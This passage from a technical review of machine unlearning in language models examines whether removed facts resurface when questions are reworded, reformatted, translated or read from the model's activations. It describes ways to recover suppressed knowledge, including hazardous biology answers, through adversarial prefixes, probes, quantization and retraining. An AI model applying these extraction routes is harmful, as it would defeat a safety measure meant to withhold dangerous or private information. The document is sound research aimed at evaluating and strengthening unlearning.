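After unlearning, rewordings that changed the modal verb, such as turning "Which genre does she write in?" into "Can you say which genre she writes in?", were the best at bringing out the answer in all three families. This doesn't show that unlearning is especially weak against modal verbs, because these rewordings were already the best before unlearning, and their lead over the next-best kind shrank from about 23 points before SimNPO to about 9 after. The result also rests on only 28 questions.

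The changes between the two columns are more informative about unlearning than the ranking is. All five kinds of rewording that rearrange the sentence gained between 4 and 7 points, while the four that mainly swap words lost between 2 and 10. This suggests that SimNPO's forgetting carries over better when a question's words change than when its structure does. The evidence is modest because the researchers give no margins of error for these scores.

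Win rates also don't measure how much leaks. Every win for one kind is a loss for another, so the nine scores average 50 both before and after unlearning. A model that had forgotten everything could produce the same ranking as one that had forgotten nothing.

Skow and colleagues give an example of one question about an invented author worded in two ways. After unlearning, the correct answer had a likelihood of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me the full name of" and gave the author's city of birth before the date, and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name of" and gave the date first. These scores are adjusted for the length of the answer, so they are roughly the probability of each successive token, and the difference compounds over longer answers. A ten-token answer would have a probability of about 15 percent at 0.827 per token and less than 1 percent at 0.621. Both scores are still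 high, and neither wording gives much sign that the model has forgotten the author.

### One rewording per question

In a milder test, Choi, Yang and Park (2026, *SAUL*) used a GPT model to reword the TOFU questions and tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after it had unlearned two invented authors (40 forget questions). Their method, SAUL, lowers the probability of the forget answers only until it is low enough, then concentrates on the retain set. BLUR gives forgetting priority over retention, and PDU maximizes forgetting within a limit on the damage to the retain set. A GPT judge counted the correct answers.

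| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| BLUR | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| PDU | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| SAUL | about 1% | 1.5% |

The top row shows the opposite trend from the RWKU results. One rewording lowered the original model's accuracy because the model had learned these invented authors from a fixed set of question-answer pairs and had not fully generalized from them. Its accuracy on the other invented authors also fell, from 90 to 57 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary real-world facts stayed at about 80 percent.

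The increase from 36 to 49 percent understates BLUR's weakness. The original model also scored almost exactly 49 percent on the reworded questions, so BLUR had removed almost nothing on those questions. PDU had removed about a quarter of what the original model could answer.

SAUL hardly changed, and neither did five simpler or competing methods in the same test, which all stayed at 2.5 percent or below on the reworded questions. The researchers had pushed all these methods hard, tuning each one until its answers had a word-overlap score of about 0.03 with the correct ones, whereas BLUR and PDU stood at 0.28 and 0.17. So the methods that hold up under rewording are the ones that went furthest below 0.36, the score of Llama-2-7B before it had seen the authors. The model still worked, though. After SAUL, it answered 52 percent of the reworded retain questions, compared with 57 percent before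 unlearning.

Despite SAUL's near-perfect score, its answers to the reworded forget questions had an average word overlap of 0.13 with the correct answers, up from 0.02 on the original questions, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs. At least one run must have produced answers that shared many words with the correct ones, even though the judge marked almost none of them as correct.

Another way to make wording matter less is to have a separate model decide what to suppress. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) leave the language model's parameters unchanged and use a small model to compare each incoming question with the forget set. If they are similar enough, the system rotates the language model's activations away from the forget material while it answers. The small model represents texts on the same topic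 similarly whatever their wording, and Turani and colleagues report that paraphrasing does not affect this check.

Even when the gate opens reliably, the model may still reveal the answer. On two TOFU forget sets, the model's answers after the intervention still had word-overlap scores of 0.50 and 0.56 with the correct ones. On the smaller set, the model passed TOFU's main test of resemblance to a retain-only model, so some of that overlap may be what a model would produce without having been trained on the forget set.

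### Why the average and the worst case differ

The same set of answers can produce a large gap or no gap at all. Suppose researchers ask each question in n different wordings. Let W be the share of facts that at least one wording reveals, and A the share of all the answers that are correct. Each fact counted in W comes out under at least one wording and at most all n, so

$$\frac{W}{n} \le A \le W$$

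In the RWKU test, W was 42.0 percent for NPO with nine rewordings, so the average must be between 4.7 and 42.0 percent. NPO scored 24.4 percent on the original questions, which is within that range, so a study that averaged over the same answers could have reported that rewording made the model leak more, less or the same amount. For GradDiff, the average could be as low as 1.3 percent, which most researchers would call a success.

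Averages also come out small because some rewordings make a fact easier to recall and others make it harder, so the effects partly cancel. The original model's score falls on reworded TOFU, which shows that rewording can make recall harder. Taking the worst case counts only the rewordings that help recall, and also gives the model more chances to reveal the fact.

Which figure to use depends on who will be asking. The average over wordings that people use estimates how often someone who asks once will get the answer. A single rewording gives a rougher estimate, which is enough to notice that a method like BLUR depends heavily on the exact question. It isn't enough to show that a fact is safe, because it gives little evidence about untested wordings.

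For hazardous knowledge or someone's private details, the worst case across rewordings is the better guide. This is true even for a public chatbot whose users each ask only once, because together they try many wordings and any user can publish the answer.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which method looks best. When Singh and colleagues scored the RWKU answers by word overlap on the original questions, GradDiff did slightly better than JensUn, at 1.6 percent against 1.8 percent. With the judge and the strictest worst case, models unlearned with GradDiff still gave 22.1 percent of the facts, compared with 6.1 percent for JensUn.

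## Does forgetting carry over to other kinds of question?

Unlike a reworded question, a different kind of question can change the form of the answer, for instance from a phrase to a single letter. Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to test whether forgetting persists when the format changes. It tests the same knowledge about RWKU's 200 famous people in four formats. The examples below use those formats but do not come from ORT.

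| Format | Example | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Which martial art did Bruce Lee create? | Jeet Kune Do |
| Fill in the blank | Bruce Lee is the creator of the martial art ___. | Jeet Kune Do |
| Multiple choice | Which martial art did Bruce Lee create? (A) Wing Chun (B) Hapkido (C) Jeet Kune Do (D) Krav Maga | C |
| Spelled out | Which martial art did Bruce Lee create? Answer one character at a time. | J-e-e-t K-u-n-e D-o |

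For each format, Ye and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer before and after unlearning. If that probability goes from 0.50 to 0.29, say, the relative drop is 42 percent. These are the relative drops on Llama-3-8B:

| Format | GA | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42% | 58% |
| Fill in the blank | 49% | 34% |
| Multiple choice | 20% | 6% |
| Spelled out | 15% | 19% |

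Neither method comes close to removing the knowledge. Even on plain questions, the right answer keeps 58 percent of its earlier probability after GA and 42 percent after refusal training. Refusal training does better on plain questions and GA does better on fill-in-the-blank questions, so a developer who tested only one format would choose the method that does worse on the other.

GA does about as well on fill-in-the-blank questions as on plain questions, probably because both have the same answer. GA lowers the probability of the tokens in "Jeet Kune Do", and filling the blank takes the same tokens. When the answer is the letter C or the separate characters J, e, e and t, it uses different tokens, whose probability GA did not lower, and the drop is less than half as large. NPO also acts on the tokens of the forget answers, so it could have the same weakness.

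Refusal training depends more on the form of the question, because the model learns to decline prompts that look like the ones it trained on. Refusal carries over less well to unfinished sentences and multiple-choice prompts, which call for a completion or a letter. This explanation fits the spelled-out format less well, because the drop there is only 19 percent even though a request to spell a name is still a question.

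Ye and colleagues call the general problem form-dependent bias and propose a method, ROCR, that redirects the model's concept of the target without any training on text. In some of their results with a Mistral model, the model lost almost as much of the knowledge it should have kept as of the knowledge it should have forgotten, so a large drop in those results is poor evidence of targeted forgetting in any format.

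### What guessing is worth

The multiple-choice row needs a correction for guessing before it can be compared with the others. Llama-3-8B gave the right option a probability of about 71 percent before unlearning. With four options, a model that knew nothing about Bruce Lee would still average about 25 percent, a relative drop of about 65 percent. On a plain question, the drop could be close to 100 percent.

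One way to correct for this is to ask how much of the advantage over guessing has gone. With p₀ and p₁ for the probability before and after unlearning, and g for the guessing level, that is

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0 - g}$$

GA's 20 percent drop lowers the probability from 71 to about 57 percent. This 14-point loss is 31 percent of the original 46-point advantage over guessing. By the same measure, refusal training's 6 percent drop becomes 9 percent. The guessing floor therefore accounts for about half of the gap between GA's results on plain questions and on multiple choice, but almost none of the gap for refusal training.

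This depends on the number of options. With three, GA would have removed 38 percent of the advantage, close to its 42 percent on plain questions, and with two it would have removed 68 percent. Even with two options, refusal training would have removed only 20 percent, compared with 58 percent on plain questions. The finding that refusals don't transfer to multiple choice is therefore more reliable than the same finding for GA's forgetting. The correction doesn't affect the results for spelled-out answers, where GA did worst.

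A model that has forgotten the target facts may still score above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. Suppose it has forgotten which martial art Bruce Lee created but still knows that Wing Chun is much older than he was and that other people founded Hapkido and Krav Maga. It can then choose Jeet Kune Do by elimination, using only facts that the developer did not ask it to forget.

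Some questions also contain clues that help a model answer them without knowing the subject. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although details about one author should not help with questions about another. The model had presumably learned patterns in how the questions and their options were written. A model that has forgotten an author could use the same patterns to answer questions about that author.

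*POPS* (2026) tests a model that handles images as well as text, and its results give a second check on the effect of the chance floor. GA lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 43.5 to 40.2 percent, a relative drop of 7.6 percent, and fill-in accuracy from 25.7 to 14.5 percent, a relative drop of 43.6 percent. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Measured from that floor, the multiple-choice drop is 18 percent, and the difference between the formats shrinks from almost sixfold to about two and a half times. The remaining difference is in the same direction as in GA's results on ORT, but it depends on a change of three percentage points in the multiple-choice score.

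### When the forget set already mixes formats

Forgetting stays close to the form of the training data, so a developer might put several question formats into the forget set. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) did so with claims from scientific papers, including retracted ones. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote eight questions: two multiple-choice, two true/false, two fill-in-the-blank and two assertion–reason questions, which ask whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other. The researchers divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims, ran unlearning on one set and tested the model on both.

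The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning on the first set, for four of their runs. NPO here includes training on a retain set. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

| Model, papers and method | Set used in unlearning | Other set, same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, computer science, GradDiff | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
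| Llama-3-8B, computer science, GradDiff | 93.7 → 74.1 | 77.6 → 80.0 | 64.7 → 63.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine, NPO | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, retracted papers, NPO | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

In the two GradDiff runs, the model did worse on the questions it was trained to forget but about as well as before on other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude from results like these that current methods suppress the surface form of a claim without removing the claim itself.

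Their Llama results with NPO don't fit that conclusion, because the forgetting carried over fully to the other set. MMLU scores also fell by 13 to 18 points. Accuracy on the retain questions, which the method had trained on, showed little sign of this damage in the medical run, where it rose. GradDiff on OLMo was an odder exception. Running it on the second set of computer science questions lowered accuracy by under 6 points on that set and by 16 on the first.

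The lowest scores in the table are too low to come from guessing. A model that guessed would get about 37 percent right if the four formats were equally common and the assertion–reason questions had four options. Llama got 12.8 percent on the second set of questions about retracted papers. Either it had stopped giving valid answers or it was avoiding the right ones, which would require some information about which answers are right.

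True/false questions illustrate the second possibility. If unlearning lowers the probability of the answer "True", nearly all of that probability may go to "False", because the prompt offers no other reply. The score can then fall toward zero, even though a model that knew nothing would get half the questions right. Anyone who noticed could recover the claim by reversing the answer. This may help explain why Paul and colleagues found stronger forgetting on true/false and assertion–reason questions than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, even though a guess is more likely to be right on a true/false question than on a multiple-choice one.

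Fill-in-the-blank questions resisted unlearning in Paul and colleagues' test, whereas GA had its largest effect on them in ORT. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests use blanks differently. Paul and colleagues print two possible endings in brackets after each blank and the model picks one, while in ORT the model has to produce the answer unaided.

Another difficulty is that a model might guess some of the claims without having seen the paper. One claim is that training a multilingual system on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages. Most people in the field would expect this, so a model could well choose it from a list. Paul and colleagues looked for signs that the claims were in the model's training data, and checked that its answers held up when they changed the order of the options. Neither check measures how often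 a model without the paper would get the question right.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but a person seeking help with a pathogen would want an explanation. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice and written answers after applying twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biology texts as the forget set. Refusal-based methods need questions to decline, so for those GPT-4o turned the texts into question-answer pairs. A separate model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. Before unlearning, 70 percent of the answers did.

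The refusal-based methods did worse than the others on multiple choice, as they did in ORT, and the studies agree most on this pattern. Their results on written answers varied widely. After ELM, which steers the model toward the replies of a self-described novice, 38 percent of the written answers still implied the correct one. The figure was 24 percent for DPO and 7 percent for IDK+AP, which adds a term to refusal training to protect ordinary answers.

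After unlearning with NPO and RMU, models got 28 and 27 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, close to the guessing level. But 16 percent of the RMU models' written answers implied the correct one, compared with 2 percent of the NPO models'.

RMU's 16 percent may be only weak evidence of knowledge that multiple choice had missed, because the answer options may still have been in the prompt. In the one example that Fan and colleagues print, the original model's written answer begins with "B." and repeats the wording of option B, which suggests that they were. If so, a model that copied out an option at random would be right about a quarter of the time.

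NPO's 2 percent has a different explanation. In the same example, the model only repeats one meaningless fragment. Fan and colleagues found that its next-token scores for the letters A, B, C and D had all fallen to similarly low values, and the tokens that now ranked highest led to malformed text. RMU kept a pattern of scores closer to the original but changed the order of the four letters. NPO's result matches the one Reisizadeh and colleagues got on these questions.

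Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. After NPO, the model answered 36 percent of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, and its written answers implied the correct choice in 28 percent of cases. After RMU, the figures were 32 and 34 percent. On school mathematics problems that require a written solution, the RMU model solved 90 percent and the NPO model none, though their MMLU scores were only four points apart, at 76 and 72 percent.

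NPO's results on WMDP seem to conflict with ORT, where GA left multiple-choice answers largely intact. The most likely reason is that NPO's training went further. In ORT, even the plain answers kept most of their probability after GA, whereas NPO on Llama removed nearly every correct written answer about biology and much of the model's ability to write. A model that can no longer produce sentences will fail open questions on every subject, however they are worded. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports the same kind of damage from GA and GradDiff, with empty, very short or repetitive replies when the models had to write out answers to MMLU questions.

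An attack can also appear to succeed or fail depending on which of the model's outputs is scored. Feng and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that, when placed before a question, would elicit the answer that unlearning had suppressed. The string restored nearly all of the model's original accuracy when they took its answer to be the most probable of the four letters, but it barely helped when the model had to write the answer as text.

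That pattern would fit a model that still has the knowledge but can reach it only through the letters. Feng and colleagues also suggest that the string itself may supply information. To test this, they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorized them, searched for a string that worked on that copy, and then gave the string to the ordinary version of the model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent with its parameters unchanged. A jump of that size in a multiple-choice score can therefore come from the prompt, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

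## Why does unlearning stay tied to the wording it was trained on?

A fact can survive unlearning in two ways, both of which count as under-forgetting. The model may answer a question from the forget set with the same fact in other words, as happened with the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who "mainly writes in English". Or it may stop giving an answer to the original question but still give it when the question is changed. The first can happen because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of other answers to the same question, and some of those may contain the same fact. This applies to each question separately, so it does not explain the second.

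### The same question, answered in other words

Suppose a model gives the exact answer in the forget set with probability 0.90, a paraphrase of it with probability 0.07, and answers that don't reveal the fact with probability 0.03. Its chance of revealing the fact is 0.97. Unlearning then cuts the probability of the exact answer to 0.05, so the combined probability of the paraphrase and the remaining answers rises from 0.10 to 0.95. If they keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 0.665, and the chance of revealing the fact falls only to 0.715.

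More generally, let t be the new probability of the exact answer and s the paraphrases' share of all the remaining probability. The model then reveals the fact with probability

$$t + (1-t)\,s$$

In the example, s is 0.7, so even removing the exact answer completely would leave a 70 percent chance of a leak.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the *squeezing effect*, a side effect of gradient ascent in methods such as DPO. Li, Wang and colleagues proposed that this effect is why unlearned models paraphrase the answers they were supposed to forget.

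The assumption that the other answers keep their proportions turns out to be generous to GA. Treat each complete answer as one option with a score z, where higher scores mean higher probabilities. One small GA step of size η against the exact answer y changes the scores as follows:

$$z_y \to z_y - \eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

GA boosts each of the other answers in proportion to the probability it already has, so a paraphrase at 0.07 gets seventy times the boost of an answer at 0.001. If the remaining 0.03 is split evenly among thirty answers, the paraphrase reaches about 0.92 by the time GA has brought the exact answer down to 0.05. The model still reveals the fact about 97 percent of the time, but now mostly through the paraphrase.

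This calculation treats answers as unrelated options in a simple classifier. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar simplified model, with fixed features, and notes that earlier work reproduced the squeezing effect in that setting. In a real language model, the paraphrase shares words and parameters with the exact answer, so lowering the probability of one also tends to lower the probability of the other. Whether the paraphrase ends up more or less likely therefore has to be tested by experiment.

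Li, Wang and colleagues tracked how the probability of different answers changed during unlearning, using TOFU and a small Llama model that had to forget 20 authors. They collected many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into a top 20 percent, a middle 40 percent and a bottom 40 percent. A language model rated the top group closest in meaning to the original answers. Under both GA and NPO, the top group at first became more probable as the exact original answers became less probable. GA eventually damaged the model so badly that the top group's probability fell too, while under NPO it stayed high. After NPO, the model's answers were nearly as close in meaning to the originals as the top group was, and much closer than a retrained model's answers.

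A standard score can hide a fact that the model still reveals, as the example of Hsiao Yun-Hwa shows. The original answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the word-overlap score (ROUGE-L) dropped from 1.00 to 0.20, which looks like successful forgetting. But the words the two answers still share, "writes in English", contain the whole fact. This example is weak evidence of memory by itself, since a model that had never heard of the author might also guess English. The comparison with the retrained model is stronger evidence, although it covers only one small model and invented facts, and the similarity scores don't show how often the model gave away a particular fact.

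When unlearning lowers the probability of some outputs, the probability of others must rise. Which ones rise depends on the model. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process at the level of single tokens, which it calls the probability seesaw. The paper examines the five most probable next tokens on questions about private details. Llama 2 had several likely candidates. After NPO, the token that had been second most likely became the most likely, and it can still reveal the fact. GA also suppressed the next candidates, which left the probability on random tokens. Gemma 2 had only one likely candidate, so suppressing it immediately spread the probability over random tokens.

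This fits the formula above, because a model with no likely second choice has a small s. It also suggests that squeezing should be worst for facts that a model can express in several likely ways. Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with example distributions but don't measure whether models with a larger number of likely candidates leak more often, so that remains a conjecture. They also focus more on fluency than on leakage. They attribute the repetitive text that GA and NPO produce to the seesaw, and their own method instead trains the model on new, harmless answers.

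If squeezing is the main problem, then suppressing likely paraphrases along with the exact answer should help, as the bootstrapping losses proposed by Li, Wang and colleagues aim to do. But this may not help with a new question. Results in *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) suggest this difference. After Llama-2-7B had unlearned two TOFU authors, it still gave paraphrased answers a probability of up to 17.48 percent on the original questions, and this probability tended to be higher when the questions were also reworded.

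### A different question

To see how unlearning one question affects another, consider a single GA step. Let g be the gradient of log p(y|x), a list with one number for each parameter that shows how the log probability changes as that parameter increases. GA moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. Let g′ be the gradient for another question x′ and its answer y′. For a small step, calculus gives

$$\log p(y'|x';\,\theta - \eta g) \approx \log p(y'|x';\,\theta) - \eta\, g' \cdot g$$

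The inner product g′ · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if both answers depend on the parameters in similar ways, and then GA on the first question also makes the answer to the second less probable. If the inner product is zero, the second answer's probability doesn't change. If it is negative, the second answer becomes more probable, as happens in squeezing. In the simple classifier above, the inner product for the exact answer and its paraphrase is about −0.155 at the start.

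For the trained question itself, the inner product is g · g, which can't be negative, so GA always works on its own training examples. For any other question, the share of the forgetting that carries over is

$$\frac{g' \cdot g}{g \cdot g}$$

To illustrate partial alignment, suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.90 for the right answer to every version of a question, and GA lowers its log probability on the trained version by 3. If the share stays constant throughout training, the other versions end up as follows.

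| Share carried over | Fall in log probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained wording) | 3.0 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

In a test on the trained wording, the fact would seem almost forgotten, but a user with a poorly aligned rewording would still get it about half the time. Further training would make the model even less likely to give the fact in response to partly aligned rewordings, which may be why Singh and colleagues found that the gap between original and reworded questions narrowed with longer training.

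It may also explain a weakness of NPO, which takes GA's steps but shortens them as the trained answer becomes less probable. On a single example, with small plain gradient steps and no retain set, NPO therefore follows the same path through the parameters as GA, but more slowly. The slowdown depends only on the trained wording, so training can nearly stop while the model still gives the answer to a reworded prompt.

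Changing the format can reduce the alignment further, which would fit the weaker forgetting that Ye and colleagues found on multiple-choice and spelled-out answers.

Li, Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version of the same one-step formula, which comes from Ren's work. It splits the inner product into three factors: how strongly the loss pushes on each token's score, how similarly the model processes the two texts, and how the push changes because the probabilities must add up to 1. Their derivation assumes that the similarity factor hardly changes during training. That is plausible for a few small steps but much less certain over a whole unlearning run, which may change the model considerably.

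### The same formula for facts that should stay

The derivation also applies when x′ is a question from the retain set, where the same inner product gives the damage. A model can therefore under-forget and over-forget at once. A rewording of the Challenger question may have a gradient poorly aligned with the original's, while the question about Usain Bolt's 100 meters, which shares the original's sentence form, may have a well-aligned one. The outcome depends on whether the model's gradients are more similar for questions that share a fact or for questions that share a form.

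Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested how far forgetting spreads to other facts about the same person. They trained a model on some facts about invented TOFU authors and used GA to unlearn five of those facts for each of 20 authors. They measured the probability of the right answers to questions about those five facts, to five other questions about the same authors, and to questions about authors who should not have been affected. In a second run, they added to the forget set five facts per author that the model had never learned.

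| Questions | Before | After GA on learned facts | After GA on learned and never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget set that the model had learned | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Other facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, unlearning damaged other facts about the authors in the forget set only slightly more than facts about the other invented authors. Nearly all of the loss was general damage, which was large enough to cut the probability of answers about authors outside the forget set by about a third. The gradients also showed that, beyond this general damage, the forget questions had almost no effect on other questions about the same person.

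The damage seems to have depended on the kind of question. Word overlap with the right answers, a separate score, fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on questions about the other invented authors, but only from 0.89 to 0.78 on questions about real ones. Questions about the invented authors look alike, and the model learned them at the same time. Either could explain why unlearning some of them also damaged answers to the others.

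Including the never-learned facts made the results worse and added little to the forgetting. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients of these facts had a much larger inner product with the gradients of the retain questions than the gradients of memorized facts did. They attribute this to overlap, arguing that a gradient with no memorized fact to remove affects the model more broadly. Gradient size is another likely cause, because an answer the model assigns low probability tends to produce a larger gradient than one it has memorized. An inner product depends on both direction and size, so this measurement cannot separate the two.

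Training on a retain set is meant to limit the damage, but it can also undo some of the forgetting. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) analyzes one step of ordinary training on a retain example and finds that the step restores some of the forgotten answer if the example's gradient is aligned with that of a forget example. The more closely the gradients align, the more the model must lose on the retain set to achieve a given amount of forgetting. In an extreme case, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured cosine similarities (alignment regardless of size, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.990 and 0.999 between forget and retain examples in a CNN and a ResNet, and linked them to heavy collateral damage. The alignment was much lower in versions of these networks that had trained long enough to generalize better. Both architectures are best known from image recognition, so the results show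 that the mechanism can occur but not how strong it is in language models.

None of these studies measured how well the gradients of two paraphrases align, which would be the most direct evidence about rewording. Kim and colleagues compared different facts, and the other two papers compared forget examples with retain examples. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) argues that the gradient from one wording may reflect only a narrow linguistic context, so it averages gradients over several wordings. That argument is a reason for its method, not a measurement of alignment.

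Xu and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that unlearning is tied to the form of a question. They used a tool that displays the strongest connections inside a model as it processes a prompt. At a strict threshold, the tool showed no connections in the original model but some after GA or NPO, particularly around question patterns such as "How does … background …?" They conclude that GA and NPO over-forget specific question patterns. This agrees with the gradient account, but it rests on a visual comparison, and a strong connection to a phrase doesn't by itself show that the model has stopped answering questions that contain it.

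### Knowledge that stays inside the model

Another possible explanation is that unlearning blocks an answer at the output while the model's internal activations still contain the fact. Asking a different question, training the model a little further or reading the activations directly might then recover the fact.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of how this could happen in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. A language model's output layer turns its final hidden state, a list of numbers R, into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the token probabilities unchanged. So if moving R in some direction v raises all the scores equally, the hidden state can carry information along v that never affects the output.

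Let S be the sensitive content, Z the next token, and C the prompt with any text the model has already written. Write μ_S for the average position along v when the content is S, and τ² for the variance of the noise around it. Let ε measure how unevenly a step along v changes the token scores. The main theorem gives two bounds on mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

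$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\,|\,C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. If N(μ_S) is 15 times the noise variance, the hidden state contains at least 2 bits of information about S, enough to distinguish four equally likely possibilities. If ε is zero, the next token gives no information about S beyond what the prompt already gives.

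The underlying point is sound, but the theorem is weaker support for it than it looks. It requires the noise to be independent of both the prompt and the content, but in the same set-up the prompt completely determines the hidden state, which leaves no room for such noise. The first bound also becomes trivial if S can take only a finite number of values, because the entropy power is then zero. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid this problem by treating meaning as continuous, but a fact such as a birth year has only so many possible values. The theorem also shows only that suppression without erasure is possible. The paper does not measure ε in any unlearned model, so it remains unknown whether GA or NPO produces this kind of blindness.

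If unlearning made the output layer ignore a direction in the model's activations, it would block the answer for every question that placed it in that direction, and rewording the question wouldn't recover the answer unless the new wording placed it elsewhere. Forgetting can therefore depend on wording only if different questions put the answer in different directions, or if the blocking happens earlier, while the model is processing the question.

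For each layer of an unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer, called a probe, to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They trained it on 80 percent of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20 percent. On TOFU, the probes recovered more of the forgotten information than the model's own answers did for almost every unlearning method. On MUSE's news articles, the probes recovered much of the original text from models that reproduced almost none of it themselves. For example, one article reported that the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2005. A model unlearned with NPO gave the year as 2004, but a probe on layer 28 gave 2005.

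The results for RMU suggest that the type of probe matters. Li, Pan and colleagues tested RMU on WMDP with simple probes that only chose among answer options, and found little remaining knowledge. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes that wrote out answers to the biology questions, RMU leaked more than NPO or SimNPO, even though it had scored lower on multiple choice.

A probe can also learn things during its own training, and this one trained on other questions from the same forget set. One way to control for this would be to train the same probe on a retain-only model, which exists for TOFU, and count how many held-out questions it answers correctly. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report this control. Without it, some of the recovered answers could be lucky guesses or patterns the probe picked up from the training questions. These explanations are less plausible for the verbatim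 news text than for short answers about invented authors.

Xu and colleagues found another sign that the knowledge had survived. When they rounded the unlearned models' parameters to a coarser number format, without further training, the forgetting rate fell by 9.7 percent for GA and 18.2 percent for NPO. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts, so the models must still have contained whatever came back.

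If hidden knowledge is what makes forgotten facts easy to recover, removing it from the activations should make them harder to recover. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this with PARS, which adds to NPO a penalty on anything a probe can read from selected layers. They then briefly retrained the models on a small part of the forget set. On MUSE, this raised the overlap with the original news text to 26.8 percent for PARS and 41.5 percent for NPO. (In their summary, they report that PARS cut the overlap by 61 percent compared with SAM, a hardened version of NPO, but the scores in their table give 35 percent.) On TOFU, 13.0 percent of answers implied the correct one after PARS and 18.6 percent after NPO, but retraining raised both to 20.4 percent.

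## Does removing a fact in one language remove it in others?

Translating a question changes nearly all its words but keeps its meaning, so it is a harder test of unlearning than rewording. Any user of a multilingual model can try it. The broadest evidence comes from Skow and colleagues' dataset, the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, which covers 174 language-script pairs. For example, Chinese counts once in simplified characters and once in traditional characters.

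Skow and colleagues trained small models from three families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3) on invented facts. Of these models, 81 learned the facts in one language and 22 in several. The researchers then applied SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU, stopping each run by their matched-forgetting rule, and produced 287 unlearned models.

A *route* here is a pairing of question language and answer language. If a model learned about an author in English, one route is to ask about her in Turkish and request an answer in English, and another is to ask and get the answer in Turkish. Before any unlearning, training on the facts raised the average probability of the right answer by 0.82 when the question and answer were in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were.

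The next table shows the results when Skow and colleagues unlearned the facts in the language the model had learned them in. The first three rows give the percentage of the gap to the retain-only model that unlearning closed, which is 100% minus residual access.

| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of learning | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Question in another language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
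| Question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

SimNPO averaged 82 percent in other languages, but fewer than a third of those languages reached 90 percent, and in the worst one the model kept about half of its access to the targeted facts. RMU did worse on every measure involving answers in another language.

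On average, GradDiff overshot the retain-only model, at 110.5 percent. An average like this can hide incomplete removal in one language, because overshooting in another offsets it. Two languages at 140 and 70 percent would average 105 percent, and the fact would still be partly accessible in the second. In GradDiff's worst language, 26 percent of access remained.

The percentages are also shares of unequal amounts. SimNPO left about 9 percent of the access when only the question changed language, and about 18 percent when the answer changed too. But learning had raised the probability by 0.47 in the first case and by 0.09 in the second, so the increases that remain are very roughly 0.04 and 0.02. Someone trying to recover a fact would therefore do better to change only the language of the question, even though the lower percentage in the table makes the fact look more thoroughly removed in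 that case.

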